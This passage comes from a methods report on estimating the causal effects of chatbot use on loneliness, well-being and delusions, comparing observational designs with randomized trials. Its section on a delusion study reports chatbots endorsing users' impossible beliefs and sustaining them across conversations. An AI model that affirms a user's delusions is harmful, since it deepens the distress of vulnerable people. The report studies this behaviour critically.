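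This agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. The graphs differed, but they all implied adjusting for wallet connection alone. They left out the number of sessions and the number of battles against computer opponents because they showed both as effects of fighting other players. That can't be right, since the researchers counted only sessions and battles before a player's first fight with another player. Dang and colleagues acknowledge the error and report that the size of the effect changes with the adjustment set. On data from a second game, between none and two-thirds of the runs passed, depending on the group of players.

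They then applied three further checks. In the placebo test, they shuffled the record of who had fought and estimated the effect again, which should give zero. In the subsampling test, they repeated the estimate on random parts of the data to see whether it held up. Finally, they calculated an E-value, which measures how strong a hidden confounder would have to be to explain the whole effect. If harm is RR times as common in one group as in the other, the standard formula is

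E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)).

A hidden trait could explain the whole association only if its risk ratios with both the exposure and the outcome were large enough, for example E for each.

The estimate from the game kept its sign under the placebo and subsampling checks, but so would many wrong estimates. In the earlier example, neither chatbot has any effect, yet 5.0% of A's users come to harm, against 1.6% of B's. Suppose the log doesn't record distress. Shuffling the chatbot labels gives both groups a rate of about 2.8%, so the placebo effect is zero, as it should be. But shuffling also breaks the link between the chatbot and distress, so this test can't detect a hidden confounder. Large random subsamples all show roughly the same gap, because each contains the same kind of selection. The risk ratio is 3.2, which gives an E-value of about 5.9.

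In this example, distress is seven times as common among A's users as among B's, and it makes harm ten times as likely. The resulting false effect passes the placebo and subsampling tests. It also has a high E-value, which might reassure an analyst because few known risk factors are strong enough to explain the effect away. The placebo and subsampling tests can expose faulty calculations and unstable estimates, and an E-value measures how much confounding would overturn a result, but none of them can show that there is no such confounding. Dang and colleagues reach the same conclusion from a simulation with a known effect.

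### What benchmark scores can settle

According to Jonnalagedda and colleagues, when causal discovery fails on real data, the usual explanation is that the data may have violated the method's assumptions. A failure on such data does not refute a theorem that guarantees the right answer under those assumptions. LiNGAM's results in *CausalArena* give this explanation some support. The method requires linear effects and non-Gaussian noise, and its results were relatively strongest for linear effects and for noise with outliers.

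The defense does not cover every failure, because a method can fail on a finite sample even when all its assumptions hold, as PC did in the earlier example of a chain of weak effects. Likewise, a method whose assumptions all held in the financial data would still miss small effects of the rare actions. Investigators also usually can't tell in advance whether the assumptions hold, so Jonnalagedda and colleagues recommend measuring what can be measured before running any method, such as how rare the events are, how often they coincide and how extreme the outcomes get.

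A method can also lose to a rival when the data meet its own assumptions and violate the rival's, and the type of graph in the benchmark can decide which one wins. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, simulated linear systems with 50 variables, 1,000 samples and slightly non-Gaussian noise. These data met the assumptions of DirectLiNGAM but violated the Gaussian noise assumption of FLOP, a method that searches for the best-fitting class of equivalent graphs. FLOP made fewer errors than DirectLiNGAM on random graphs. It made more on chains without colliders, because each chain belongs to a class of 50 equivalent graphs and FLOP could only pick one at random.

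A method's score can depend heavily on the benchmark. Li and colleagues have two benchmarks of everyday processes, *TabCausal* and *CausalArena*, each with 100 scenarios from ten domains. PC has an F1 of 0.65 in *TabCausal* but 0.33 in *CausalArena*, probably mainly because *CausalArena*'s scenarios have larger graphs.

Kugler and colleagues argue that the field has no shared standard for deciding which assumptions are acceptable. For example, most researchers treat faithfulness as basic, but a rival condition would serve equally well. It requires that any correlation that is zero, before or after linear adjustment for other variables, be zero because of the graph's structure. Neither condition implies the other, neither can be tested, and the usual argument that exact cancellations are improbable supports both equally. The researchers want papers to explain why an assumption is plausible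 and when it fails, and they want benchmarks that break assumptions one at a time. An investigator could use such benchmarks to learn how quickly a method deteriorates as, say, a hidden confounder grows stronger, but not to learn how strong the confounder is in a particular log.

*Causal Discovery Grounding and the Naturalness Assumption* (Soares, Koukorinis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for judging whether an analyst can rule out serious hidden confounding between a given treatment and outcome. Instead of faithfulness, the method assumes "naturalness," which roughly means that weak associations in observational data do not conceal strong causal dependencies. What counts as weak or strong may differ between fields, so the method estimates how the strength of associations relates to the strength of causal dependencies, using earlier problems of the same kind for which randomized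 trials have revealed the true effects. It then applies this estimate to a new problem that has only observational data, producing a range of possible effects that reflects uncertainty about the relationship itself.

The method's main drawback is that it needs trials, which the researchers assume are free of selection bias and measurement error. Without trials, the answer depends on the analyst's prior beliefs. Someone also has to decide which problems are similar enough to learn from. An AI company that has run hundreds of randomized tests of new features already has much of the data it needs. But it would have to argue that lonely people's choice of a companion chatbot resembles, for instance, other users' choice of a new voice setting, and it couldn't establish that from the test results.

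## Studies that follow users and conversations over time

A cause comes before its effect, so researchers who measure the same people or conversations repeatedly can use time order as evidence of causal direction. If someone uses a companion chatbot heavily in March and reports loneliness in July, the later loneliness can't have caused the earlier use. But that person may already have been lonely in March, or something that happened in February may have caused both.

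### Granger causality and the cross-lagged panel model

One series Granger-causes another if its past improves prediction of the other beyond what the other's own past gives. Elvira (2026), in *From Granger causality to causal structure in dynamical systems*, writes the definition in terms of prediction errors. Chatbot use Granger-causes loneliness if

var(error using the whole past) < var(error using the past without chatbot use),

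where the error is the gap between actual loneliness and the best prediction of it. Researchers usually test this with a linear model. In its simplest form, with L for loneliness, C for chatbot use and t for the period,

Lₜ = a·Lₜ₋₁ + b·Cₜ₋₁ + noise

Cₜ = c·Cₜ₋₁ + d·Lₜ₋₁ + noise.

The coefficients a and c measure how strongly each variable persists. If b is not zero, earlier use helps predict later loneliness after accounting for earlier loneliness, so use Granger-causes loneliness. If d is not zero, loneliness Granger-causes use. Both can be true. The cross-lagged panel model applies these two equations to many people surveyed a few times instead of to one long series. Its cross-lagged coefficients are b and d.

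Elvira stresses that Granger causality is about prediction and does not imply that changing one series would change the other. The linear test also assumes that the data include every relevant cause and contain no measurement noise. In one of Elvira's examples, breathing affects both heart rate and blood pressure, which do not affect each other. If nobody records breathing, heart rate can still appear to Granger-cause blood pressure.

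A hidden cause can make chatbot use appear to cause a later outcome. Suppose people who are about to move to a new city download a companion app the month before and feel lonely the month after. Use comes first and predicts loneliness, but the move explains both. *Validity of time reversal for testing Granger causality* (2015) notes that Granger warned about omitted variables. Its simulations show that a refined test that repeats the analysis with time reversed still can't rule out a hidden common cause.

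*Testing Granger Non-Causality in Panels with Cross-Sectional Dependencies* (2022) proves that, under assumptions that include faithfulness, a hidden cause produces a two-way result unless it takes longer to reach one series than the other, in which case it can produce a one-way result. The paper therefore suggests discarding two-way results, although this misses some real effects. That is a serious drawback in research on chatbots, where mutual influence is often the hypothesis under study.

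The time between surveys also affects which effects a study can detect. If chatbot use reduces contact with friends after a month, and less contact causes loneliness a month later, monthly surveys can show both steps, but surveys every two months would show use predicting loneliness directly. Surveys four months apart would probably miss an effect on mood that fades within a week, so a null result can also mislead.

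### Comparing people with each other or with themselves

The basic cross-lagged model doesn't separate differences between people from changes within them. Suppose that loneliness never changes and chatbot use has no effect on it. Each survey measures loneliness imperfectly, so scores from two waves have a correlation of 0.7. Lonelier people use chatbots more, and use has a correlation of 0.25 with the loneliness score at either wave. The standardized cross-lagged coefficient is then

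b = (0.25 − 0.7 × 0.25) / (1 − 0.25²) = 0.08.

An analyst would conclude that chatbot use predicts an increase in loneliness, even though nobody became lonelier. Adjusting for a noisy measure removes only part of the difference between people, as in the earlier example of an imperfect distress classifier.

The random-intercept version of the model avoids this error by splitting each score into the person's own average and a deviation from it:

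Lᵢₜ = averageᵢ + deviationᵢₜ.

It then applies the two equations to the deviations, usually after removing any shared trend. The coefficient b now measures whether people who use a chatbot more than they usually do are lonelier than usual at the next wave. In the example, the deviations in loneliness are only measurement error, so b is zero. The model needs at least three waves. *The relationships between social internet use, social contact, and loneliness* applied it to four waves of data on 1,923 Dutch adults aged 55 and over. Social internet use predicted slightly lower loneliness later (β = −0.07), while loneliness did not predict later internet use.

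Confusing levels with changes can reverse the apparent effect. *Balancing promise and concern in AI therapy* describes a hypothetical chatbot user, Jonny, whose loneliness score falls from the maximum of 32 to 22 during a study. Jonny has improved but may still end the study lonelier than the other participants. If Jonny was also a heavy user, this result could make heavy use look linked to loneliness in an analysis of final scores, even one that adjusts for starting scores.

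Comparing people with their own averages removes all constant influences, measured or unmeasured, such as temperament or upbringing, but not influences that change during the study. The move to a new city would also bias the random-intercept model's estimates, because it raises both use and loneliness above that person's usual level.

### Two-way influence in delusional conversations

A chat log contains far more time points than a survey. In *The Dynamics of Delusion*, Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026) analyzed 390,447 messages from 19 people who had experienced delusions while using chatbots. They asked whether users and chatbots reinforce each other's false statements, or chatbots merely echo beliefs that would have developed anyway. Trying to induce delusions experimentally would be unethical, so they relied on time order.

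An AI classifier labeled whether each message endorsed a delusion, which the researchers define as an impossible or extremely implausible belief, without implying a psychiatric diagnosis. For user messages, the classifier found 80% of the endorsements that a majority of three human raters identified, and 67% of its flags were correct. For chatbot messages, the figures were 82% and 75%. The human raters agreed only moderately with one another.

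The statistical model has four pathways, since each speaker can influence the other and also their own later messages. For the user,

log-odds(next message endorses a delusion) = α + β₁·z₁ + β₂·z₂,

where z₁ is the accumulated influence of the chatbot's earlier endorsements and z₂ that of the user's own. A matching equation predicts the chatbot's messages. Each influence grows with new endorsements and then decays:

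zₜ = e^(−λ) × (zₜ₋₁ + new endorsements).

A larger β means a stronger immediate influence, and a larger λ means faster decay. The half-life, ln(2)/λ, is the number of turns it takes for an influence to fall by half. Slow decay lets small influences build up. If the chatbot endorses a delusion in every reply, z₁ levels off at 1 with a half-life of one turn, but at about 14 with a half-life of ten turns. Each participant has their own α and β values. All influence resets to zero when a new conversation starts.

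Mehta and colleagues then removed the term for the chatbot's influence on the user (β₁·z₁) and refitted the model. The two-way model fitted substantially better than this one-way model. In these logs, the chatbot's earlier messages therefore helped predict the user's next message beyond what the user's own earlier messages could, as Granger causality requires.

The table shows the estimated influence along each pathway. Adding 0.38 to the log-odds, for example, multiplies the odds of an endorsement by about 1.5. The last column gives the number of messages over which an influence stayed reliably correlated with its earlier level.

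| Pathway | Average added log-odds | Messages with odds at least 1.65 times higher | Persistence, in messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot → user | 0.38 | 30% | 9 |
| User → user | 0.39 | 28% | 10 |
| User → chatbot | 0.24 | 13% | 4 |
| Chatbot → chatbot | 1.09 | 47% | 17 |

Users had a strong but brief influence on the chatbot, while the chatbot's influence on users lasted longer. The chatbot's influence on itself was by far the largest, and the other three average influences are too uncertain to rank. Mehta and colleagues compare the chatbot to a flywheel that sustains a delusion the user started. They recommend testing both whether chatbots avoid endorsing delusions and whether they can recover after endorsing one.

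### Could the same pattern arise without any influence?

An unrecorded change in the user's state could also make the two-way model fit better. Suppose the chatbot has no effect on the user, and half of all conversations take place during a bad spell, when 60% of the user's messages endorse a delusion, compared with 20% at other times. The chatbot infers the user's state from the wording of the messages, and its replies endorse delusions at the same two rates. Given the user's state, all messages are independent.

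| User's last message endorsed a delusion | Chatbot's reply endorsed it | Chance that the user's next message does |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 28% |
| No | Yes | 44% |
| Yes | No | 44% |
| Yes | Yes | 56% |

An endorsement from the chatbot predicts a rise of 12 to 16 percentage points, whatever the user last wrote. The reply carries information about the user's state because the chatbot has read the full text, while the statistical model has only a yes/no label. Including more of the user's earlier labels in the model would narrow the gap, but if bad spells can begin or end at any time, the latest reply will still add information.

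Mehta and colleagues' model gives each person a separate baseline (α), but that baseline stays the same throughout the person's log, so it can't account for temporary bad periods. The model describes the chatbot's effect on users as an influence that decays slowly, and a slowly changing state in the user would look the same. Similarly, if some topics make every reply more likely to endorse a delusion, the model will attribute part of this to the chatbot's influence on itself. The researchers compared the two-way model with only one alternative, in which the user drives the delusion, and did not fit a model with a hidden common cause.

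The choice of participants makes a hidden change in mental state more likely. Many came from the Human Line Project, a support group for people who feel that chatbots have harmed them, and others came through media contacts. All had gone through fairly severe episodes, so their mental state probably changed during the period of the logs. People whose chatbot talked them out of a false belief would have little reason to join such a group. The sample therefore can't show how often chatbots reinforce delusions, or how they affect users who never have a severe episode.

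The labeling itself may create some of the dependence. The classifier was given the three preceding messages along with the one it was labeling. It needed this context because "Yes, exactly" endorses a delusion only if the previous message stated one. But the context could also make it more likely to flag ambiguous messages after the chatbot has said something delusional.

Suppose 5% of a user's messages endorse a delusion whatever the chatbot says, and the classifier flags 80% of them. If it also wrongly flags 2% of the other messages after an ordinary reply and 6% after a delusional one, the share of messages flagged rises from 5.9% to 9.7%. The odds of a message being flagged are then 1.7 times as high after a delusional reply, although the user's behavior has not changed. Mehta and colleagues could check for this by relabeling each user message with the chatbot's messages hidden, although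 some genuine endorsements would then be unrecognizable.

The researchers acknowledge several of these limits. They use "influence" to mean statistical dependence over time, and warn that hidden confounding or a badly specified model could distort their estimates. They model the labels as error-free, and the labels describe a message's content, not its writer's beliefs. They did not study how users respond when a chatbot refuses or corrects them. They also warn that others might mistake the findings for causal evidence, although their comparison to a flywheel encourages that interpretation.

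The study is evidence against the simplest version of the echo theory, in which a chatbot's messages add nothing to a prediction based on the user's own messages. It doesn't show whether a different reply would have changed what the user wrote next. Researchers can directly test how the chatbot responds to a changed conversation by editing a transcript and running the model again, but they can't return a user to the same point and show them a different reply.

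### Loneliness and chatbot use over a year

When two variables affect each other in opposite ways, a single survey can miss both effects. Liu, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025) surveyed 404 regular users of companion chatbots and found that use did not directly predict loneliness after accounting for factors such as neuroticism. This could mean that use had no effect, or that lonely people used chatbots more and became less lonely as a result. Repeated surveys can separate these possibilities because they let researchers estimate a separate coefficient for each direction.

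For *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the UK, the US, Canada and Australia four times over a year. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people completed at least one survey and 979 completed all four. In each survey, between 26% and 30% of respondents had used chatbots socially in the previous four months, such as for conversation or advice on life decisions.

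The apparent causal direction depended on how the researchers measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, feeling more isolated predicted more chatbot use four months later, and more chatbot use also predicted feeling more isolated over the same interval. With a broader measure of social connection, feeling less connected significantly predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a loss of connection.

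In the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips*, Dunn suggests that social connection is a more stable part of how people see themselves, so chatbot use would be less likely to change it within months. This is plausible, but the results don't establish it. Finding a significant result for one measure and not the other doesn't show that the effects differ in size. A single question is also usually noisier than a broad scale. Unless the model separates people's averages from their deviations, noise can produce a false cross-lagged effect, as in the example with a coefficient of 0.08.

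On both measures, loneliness comes before greater use, so user selection probably explains at least part of the correlation in single surveys. The evidence that use increases loneliness is weaker, because it appears on only one measure and could reflect an unrecorded decline. For example, someone becoming depressed might turn to a chatbot early on and feel most isolated months later. Folk and Dunn adjusted for major life events such as breakups and relocations, which would help account for the move in the earlier example, but depression can deepen without any such event. They describe their analyses as exploratory and urge caution.

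*Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students*, which followed students over three waves, points partly the other way. A rise of one standard deviation in perceived support predicted a loneliness score about 0.9 points lower at the next wave, on a scale from 8 to 32. But perceived support also predicted more social anxiety, which in turn predicted more loneliness. The paper presents these results as predictions, not causal effects. Feeling supported by a chatbot is also different from using one often, so both studies could be right.

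### When the cause and the outcome come from the same survey

Following people for a year does not help if the important variables all come from the last survey. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Living with AI Companions*, surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later. They measured how intensively people used the service, how much they used it for companionship, and how much they disclosed to it. Leaving out background variables, their main model was

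later use = a·earlier use + noise

later well-being = b·later use + c·earlier use + r·earlier well-being + noise.

The product a·b is the indirect association, from earlier use through later use to well-being. For intensity of use, it was −0.03 in standard deviations and statistically significant. The direct association, c, was also −0.03 but not significant. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as support for a pathway in which early use leads to sustained use, which is associated with lower well-being.

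Only the first step of this pathway follows time order. The coefficient *b* relates use and well-being reported in the same survey. If many users fell out with friends in the eleventh month, felt worse and spent more time with the chatbot, *b* would be negative even if the chatbot had no effect. Because use persists from year to year, the coefficient *a* is positive, so the product of the two would also be negative. The model does not directly test whether well-being affects later use, because the equation for later use leaves out earlier well-being.

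The second proposed pathway, in which chatbots displace human company, has the same weakness. More intensive users spent less time with other people in person (−0.17), and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. The study asked about in-person contact only at follow-up, so all three variables come from one survey. In the quarrel example, in-person contact would fall first and chatbot use would rise as a result.

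Zhang and colleagues checked how much the timing mattered by simulating chatbot use between the two surveys as weighted mixtures of the first and last measurements, plus noise. The association with well-being was always negative, but it weakened as the first survey was given more weight, and that survey was the only measurement of use that clearly came before the outcome. This pattern would appear if recent use affected well-being, but also if low well-being led to more use. The simulation can't distinguish between these explanations because it adds no data about what happened between the surveys.

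Another problem is that the study lost 63% of its participants. Most of the original participants were no longer active on the recruitment platform. Those who returned had used chatbots less intensively at baseline and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues applied a statistical correction for dropout, but they say it can't remove bias from unobserved differences. They counted use as zero for the 108 returning participants who had stopped using chatbots, and excluding this group gave similar results.

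### Before and after a first post about Replika

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, used Reddit posts to follow people before and after they started using a companion chatbot. They identified 3,451 Replika users through phrases such as "my Replika" and collected their Reddit activity for a year on each side of their first post or comment in a Replika forum. They did the same for users of forums about general chatbots such as ChatGPT and forums about voice assistants. A third comparison group had not posted about AI assistants, so they assigned each member an arbitrary date in place of a first post.

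They matched Replika users to people in each comparison group with similar earlier activity, vocabulary and signs of distress, which left 1,984 Replika users. They then calculated a difference in differences:

effect = (after − before, Replika users) − (after − before, matched users).

Subtracting each group's earlier level removes stable differences between the groups, and subtracting the matched users' change removes trends that affect everyone. The share of posts that a classifier flagged as lonely rose more among Replika users than in any comparison group, by an estimated 0.44% to 0.58%. The estimates for language suggesting suicidal thoughts were 0.61% to 1.39%. Replika users also came to write more about other people.

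The agreement across comparison groups suggests that general interest in AI doesn't explain the rise in lonely language. Estimates for other outcomes depended heavily on the comparison group. The estimated change in how often Replika users posted was −30% relative to users of general chatbots, +50% relative to users of voice assistants, and −13% relative to people in neither group.

The method assumes that, without Replika, both groups would have changed in the same way. Yuan and colleagues checked this assumption by comparing earlier trends, but similar trends can't rule out an event that coincides with the start of use. Their interviews give reasons to expect such events. One participant had lost a partner and gave a chatbot the persona of a celebrity who resembled her. Others started during periods of loneliness. A bereaved person would probably write more posts expressing loneliness with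 or without a chatbot, and there is no reason to expect the matched users to suffer a loss at the same time.

The dates are another problem, because people may use Replika for months before they post about it. The "before" year can therefore include use, and a first post may mark a crisis or a complaint about the app. By definition, Replika users posted nothing in those forums before their date and at least once afterwards. If the classifiers also covered these posts, some of the measured change could come from a new topic, since people in a companion forum often describe being lonely.

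Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't establish causation or rule out the influence of other events in users' lives at the time. Researchers can separate changes in chatbot use from such events by deciding who changes their use and when. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) reports an experiment of this kind, in which giving up AI made people less lonely.

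## Randomized experiments and how far observational estimates miss them

In a randomized experiment, researchers assign participants to systems at random, so participants' loneliness, income or habits can't influence which system they use. Later differences between the groups that are larger than chance alone would produce are effects of the assignment. When researchers have both an experiment and observational data on the same question, they can measure how far off the observational estimate is. For chatbots and loneliness, this check is rough because the trials and surveys cover different people and different amounts of use. Researchers have made much closer comparisons on Facebook, for advertising and for the influence of friends.

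### Assigned and chosen use in one trial

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, report a four-week trial of ChatGPT with 981 participants. They randomly assigned each person to a text-only version, a voice version with a neutral manner, or a voice version with a more engaging manner, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. Everyone had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, but participants decided how much longer to talk, so the amount of use was not randomized. Their averages ranged from 1 to 28 minutes a day.

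The table compares the engaging voice, which the researchers assigned, with longer daily use, which participants chose. The figures are differences in score, on a scale of 1 to 4 for loneliness, 0 to 5 for socializing, and 1 to 5 for the other two. Longer use means one standard deviation more, or roughly 2.7 minutes a day, judging by the paper's comparisons between formats. An asterisk marks p < 0.05.

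| Outcome | Engaging voice instead of text, main model | Engaging voice instead of text, weekly model | Longer daily use, main model | Longer daily use, weekly model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | −0.034* | −0.02 | 0.034* | 0.03* |
| Socializing with people | 0.030 | 0.01 | −0.054* | −0.03* |
| Emotional dependence on AI | −0.114* | −0.05 | 0.106* | 0.03* |
| Problematic use of AI | −0.041* | −0.01 | 0.040* | 0.02* |

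The main model's standard errors are about as small as they would be with 4,900 separate people, which suggests that it treated each participant's repeated scores as independent observations. The weekly model accounts for the repeated scores and finds no significant effect of any assigned format or topic. Longer daily use still predicts worse scores on all four outcomes, but the associations are small, with a difference in loneliness of about 4% of a standard deviation.

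The right-hand columns are observational evidence, even though they come from a trial. As in the year-long surveys, an event such as a breakup could have raised both use and loneliness during the study. Fang and colleagues call the link with daily use a correlation in their summary, but write in their discussion that extended use "can reinforce negative psychosocial outcomes."

The estimates for the assigned formats have a different problem, because both models adjust for daily use, which the assignment changed. People assigned the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, and people assigned text for 4.4. Someone who uses text for six minutes a day is therefore keener than most text users, but six minutes is typical for the engaging voice. If keener users tend to be lonelier, comparing people with equal use introduces collider bias, which makes the text group look lonelier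 even if the format has no effect.

The published figures allow a rough correction. The engaging voice raised daily use by about 0.7 standard deviations, so a main model without daily use would estimate its effect on loneliness as

−0.034 + 0.7 × 0.034 = −0.010.

The same calculation shrinks the effect on emotional dependence from −0.114 to about −0.04. So roughly two-thirds of the engaging voice's apparent benefit on these two measures comes from comparing people with equal use, a comparison that the random assignment does not justify.

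Fang and colleagues also found that loneliness fell by about 0.02 points a week across all groups. They warn that holidays or the season could explain the drop, because no group went without a chatbot. Dropout is also a concern. Phang and colleagues, who describe the same trial, report that it recruited 2,539 people, so only 39% finished. Each of the nine groups had a similar number of finishers, at least 99, but the kinds of people who left could still have differed between groups.

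### Trials with other comparison groups

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or play word games for at least 10 minutes a day for three weeks. They analyzed the 155 who finished. Loneliness and social health did not differ significantly between the groups. The chatbot users reported a stronger desire for company and support than the word-game group after one week (1.95 versus 1.46 on a five-point scale) and two weeks (1.94 versus 1.49), but not after three. These were the only significant differences in about 18 comparisons, so they may be partly due to chance.

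A trial of this size had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.45 standard deviations, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect on loneliness. Chatbot users who saw Replika as more humanlike were more likely to believe it had helped their relationships (correlations of 0.61 to 0.71), but how humanlike they found it was not significantly related to their scores on a separate social health scale. An analyst who searched logs for users saying a chatbot had improved their social lives would therefore find people who believed this, whether or not it was true.

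According to the University of British Columbia's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues at the university randomly assigned 296 first-semester students to text a fellow student, talk to a chatbot that acted as a supportive friend, or write a one-sentence journal entry every day for two weeks. Loneliness fell by about 9% among students who texted a peer and by about 2% in both the chatbot and journal groups, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Without the journal group, the 2% drop might have looked like a small benefit of the chatbot.

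Texting alone may not explain the advantage of texting a peer. Petrova (2026), in *Texting a stranger works better to fight loneliness*, notes that the student pairs first met briefly in person and that most participants were not very lonely at the start. Students felt less negative after chatting with the chatbot than after journaling, but this did not reduce their loneliness over the two weeks.

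The largest of these trials varied the chatbot's personality. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. They adjusted the internal activations of an open-weight model to produce five versions, from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They also randomly assigned people to discuss either emotional topics or politics.

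Compared with the colder versions, the warmer ones changed emotional health by 0.00 standard deviations (95% confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) and social health, which included loneliness, by 0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10). These intervals rule out all but small average effects over a month. Discussing emotional topics left people's emotional health 0.06 standard deviations worse than discussing politics did. Because everyone talked to an AI, none of these figures measures the effect of using a chatbot compared with not using one. Kirk and colleagues also recruited 1,506 people who had only one conversation, but they did not randomize people between the two studies and describe comparisons between them as non-causal.

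The warmer versions did increase attachment. Sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher on a 100-point scale, and the wish for future AI companionship was about 6 points higher. If people act on that wish, a chatbot's design partly determines how much they use it. An analyst who adjusts for usage when comparing two companion chatbots could then repeat the mistake in the ChatGPT trial.

### Why short trials and long surveys can both be right

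In the surveys that followed people for a year, heavier chatbot use sometimes preceded or accompanied greater loneliness or lower well-being. The trials found that using a chatbot for a few minutes a day had little or no effect on loneliness. Confounding in the surveys could explain this difference, but the surveys and trials also measure different things.

Suppose a companion chatbot has no effect on 95% of people. The other 5% choose to use it for hours a day, and over a year this raises their loneliness by 0.5 standard deviations. They were 0.4 standard deviations lonelier than everyone else before they started.

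| Study | Result, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Three-week trial of 10 minutes a day | 0 |
| Year-long trial that gives a random half of people access | 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025 |
| Survey comparing heavy users with others after a year | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 |

All three results are correct, but none equals the effect of 0.5 on heavy users. The year-long trial would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting its average effect. A trial that recruited only people who wanted to use the chatbot heavily could detect the effect of 0.5 with far fewer participants, but researchers who expected harm would have an ethical reason not to run it.

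The participants in real studies differ in a similar way. In the trial by Fang and colleagues, 71.5% of people had never used a companion chatbot, whereas Zhang and colleagues followed active users of Character.AI. The time scale matters too. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Knowledge at Wharton describes experiments in which a single 15-minute conversation with an empathetic chatbot reduced loneliness about as much as talking to a person, but Li's team did not find the two equally effective after two weeks. Effects measured over a few minutes or a month may therefore not hold over longer periods.

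The effect of a chatbot also depends on what it replaces. In Li's trial, the chatbot did worse than a fellow student but no worse than a journal. Using a chatbot may therefore be a loss for someone who would otherwise have texted a friend, but not for someone who would otherwise have been alone. Trials fix the alternative in advance, but outside trials people choose it themselves, and logs rarely record what they would have done instead. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) describes a general trade-off in which controlled trials isolate causal effects but their interactions may be less natural.

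### Advertising on Facebook

Facebook's experiments allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can estimate the same effect twice, for the same people, outcome and period. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) used 663 advertising experiments, and the median experiment had about 7.4 million users. In each experiment, Facebook randomly split a campaign's target audience into a test group that could see the ad and a control group that could not.

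In the median experiment, 77% of the test group saw the ad. To get the effect on those people, the researchers divide the difference in outcomes between the full test and control groups by the share of the test group that saw the ad. In the earlier example, randomly offering a model raised the rate of harm by 1.2 percentage points, and 40% of people accepted the offer, so the same calculation gives 1.2 / 0.4 = 3 percentage points. Both calculations assume that assignment affects the outcome only through exposure.

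For the observational estimates, Gordon and colleagues ignored the control group and compared people in the test group who saw the ad with those in the test group who did not. This comparison is biased because people who are often online see more ads and buy more, and because Facebook shows ads to users it expects to respond. The researchers adjusted for more than 5,000 features, including age, interests, recent activity, earlier purchases from the advertiser where available, and Facebook's prediction of whether the user would respond.

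They tried two methods. Matching estimates each user's probability of seeing the ad and compares people with similar probabilities. Double machine learning also predicts the outcome, and corrects for errors that flexible prediction models tend to introduce. The table shows the median lift, the percentage by which the ad increased an outcome among people who saw it.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
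|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle steps, such as adding an item to a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final steps, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

A lift of 5% means that for every 100 people who would have bought anyway, the ad produced five more buyers. The estimate would be 24 more buyers with double machine learning and 64 with matching. These are medians across campaigns, and the errors in single campaigns varied widely. Where the experiment found a significant effect, the double machine learning estimate differed significantly from the experimental one in 75% of cases, and the matching estimate did in 91%.

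Estimates adjusted by double machine learning or matching were closer to the experimental result than the raw comparison in about 80% to 87% of cases, depending on the outcome. But double machine learning removed at least four-fifths of the raw error in only 20% to 42% of cases, and matching did so in only 8% to 15%. Errors tended to be smaller when campaigns sought new customers instead of people who had dealt with the advertiser before, when few people would have responded without the ad, and when a larger share of the test group had not seen it. They were still large under these conditions.

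Gordon and colleagues attribute the failure mainly to missing data rather than weak models. Whether someone sees an ad depends on an auction held each time a space becomes available. To reconstruct the selection, an analyst would need to know what determined whether the ad entered the auction, whether it won, and whether the user scrolled far enough to see it, but platforms typically do not keep this information. A chatbot company's router creates the same problem if it chooses a model based on query features that the company does not store.

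### Friends' influence on Facebook

Eckles and Bakshy (2017), in *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects*, got a more encouraging result with data from the same company. They asked how much more likely people are to share a link after seeing that a friend shared it. Friends often have similar interests, so two friends might share the same article even if neither influences the other.

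In the experiment, Facebook randomly hid some posts in which users' friends shared links. Users shared a link 0.130% of the time when they saw a friend's post about it and 0.019% of the time when Facebook had hidden the post, so seeing the post made sharing 6.8 times as likely. For the observational estimates, the researchers replaced the experimental control group with 677 million cases in which users had not seen a friend share the link, and adjusted for different sets of variables.

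| Adjustment | Estimated ratio | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5 | 320% |
| Age and gender | 22.4 | 231% |
| Age, gender and general Facebook activity | 20.0 | 195% |
| The same, plus past sharing from 3,703 other websites | 11.6 | 71% |
| Age, gender and past sharing from the same website | 8.9 | 31% |
| All of these | 7.4 | under 10% |

The last estimate is statistically indistinguishable from the experimental one. Most of the improvement came from adjusting for how often the user had shared links from the same website in the previous six months. Adjusting for thousands of other behaviors without this one removed less of the bias, and adjusting for age and gender removed little. This casts doubt on chatbot studies that adjust only for demographics, like the comparison of Replika and ChatGPT users at the start of this report.

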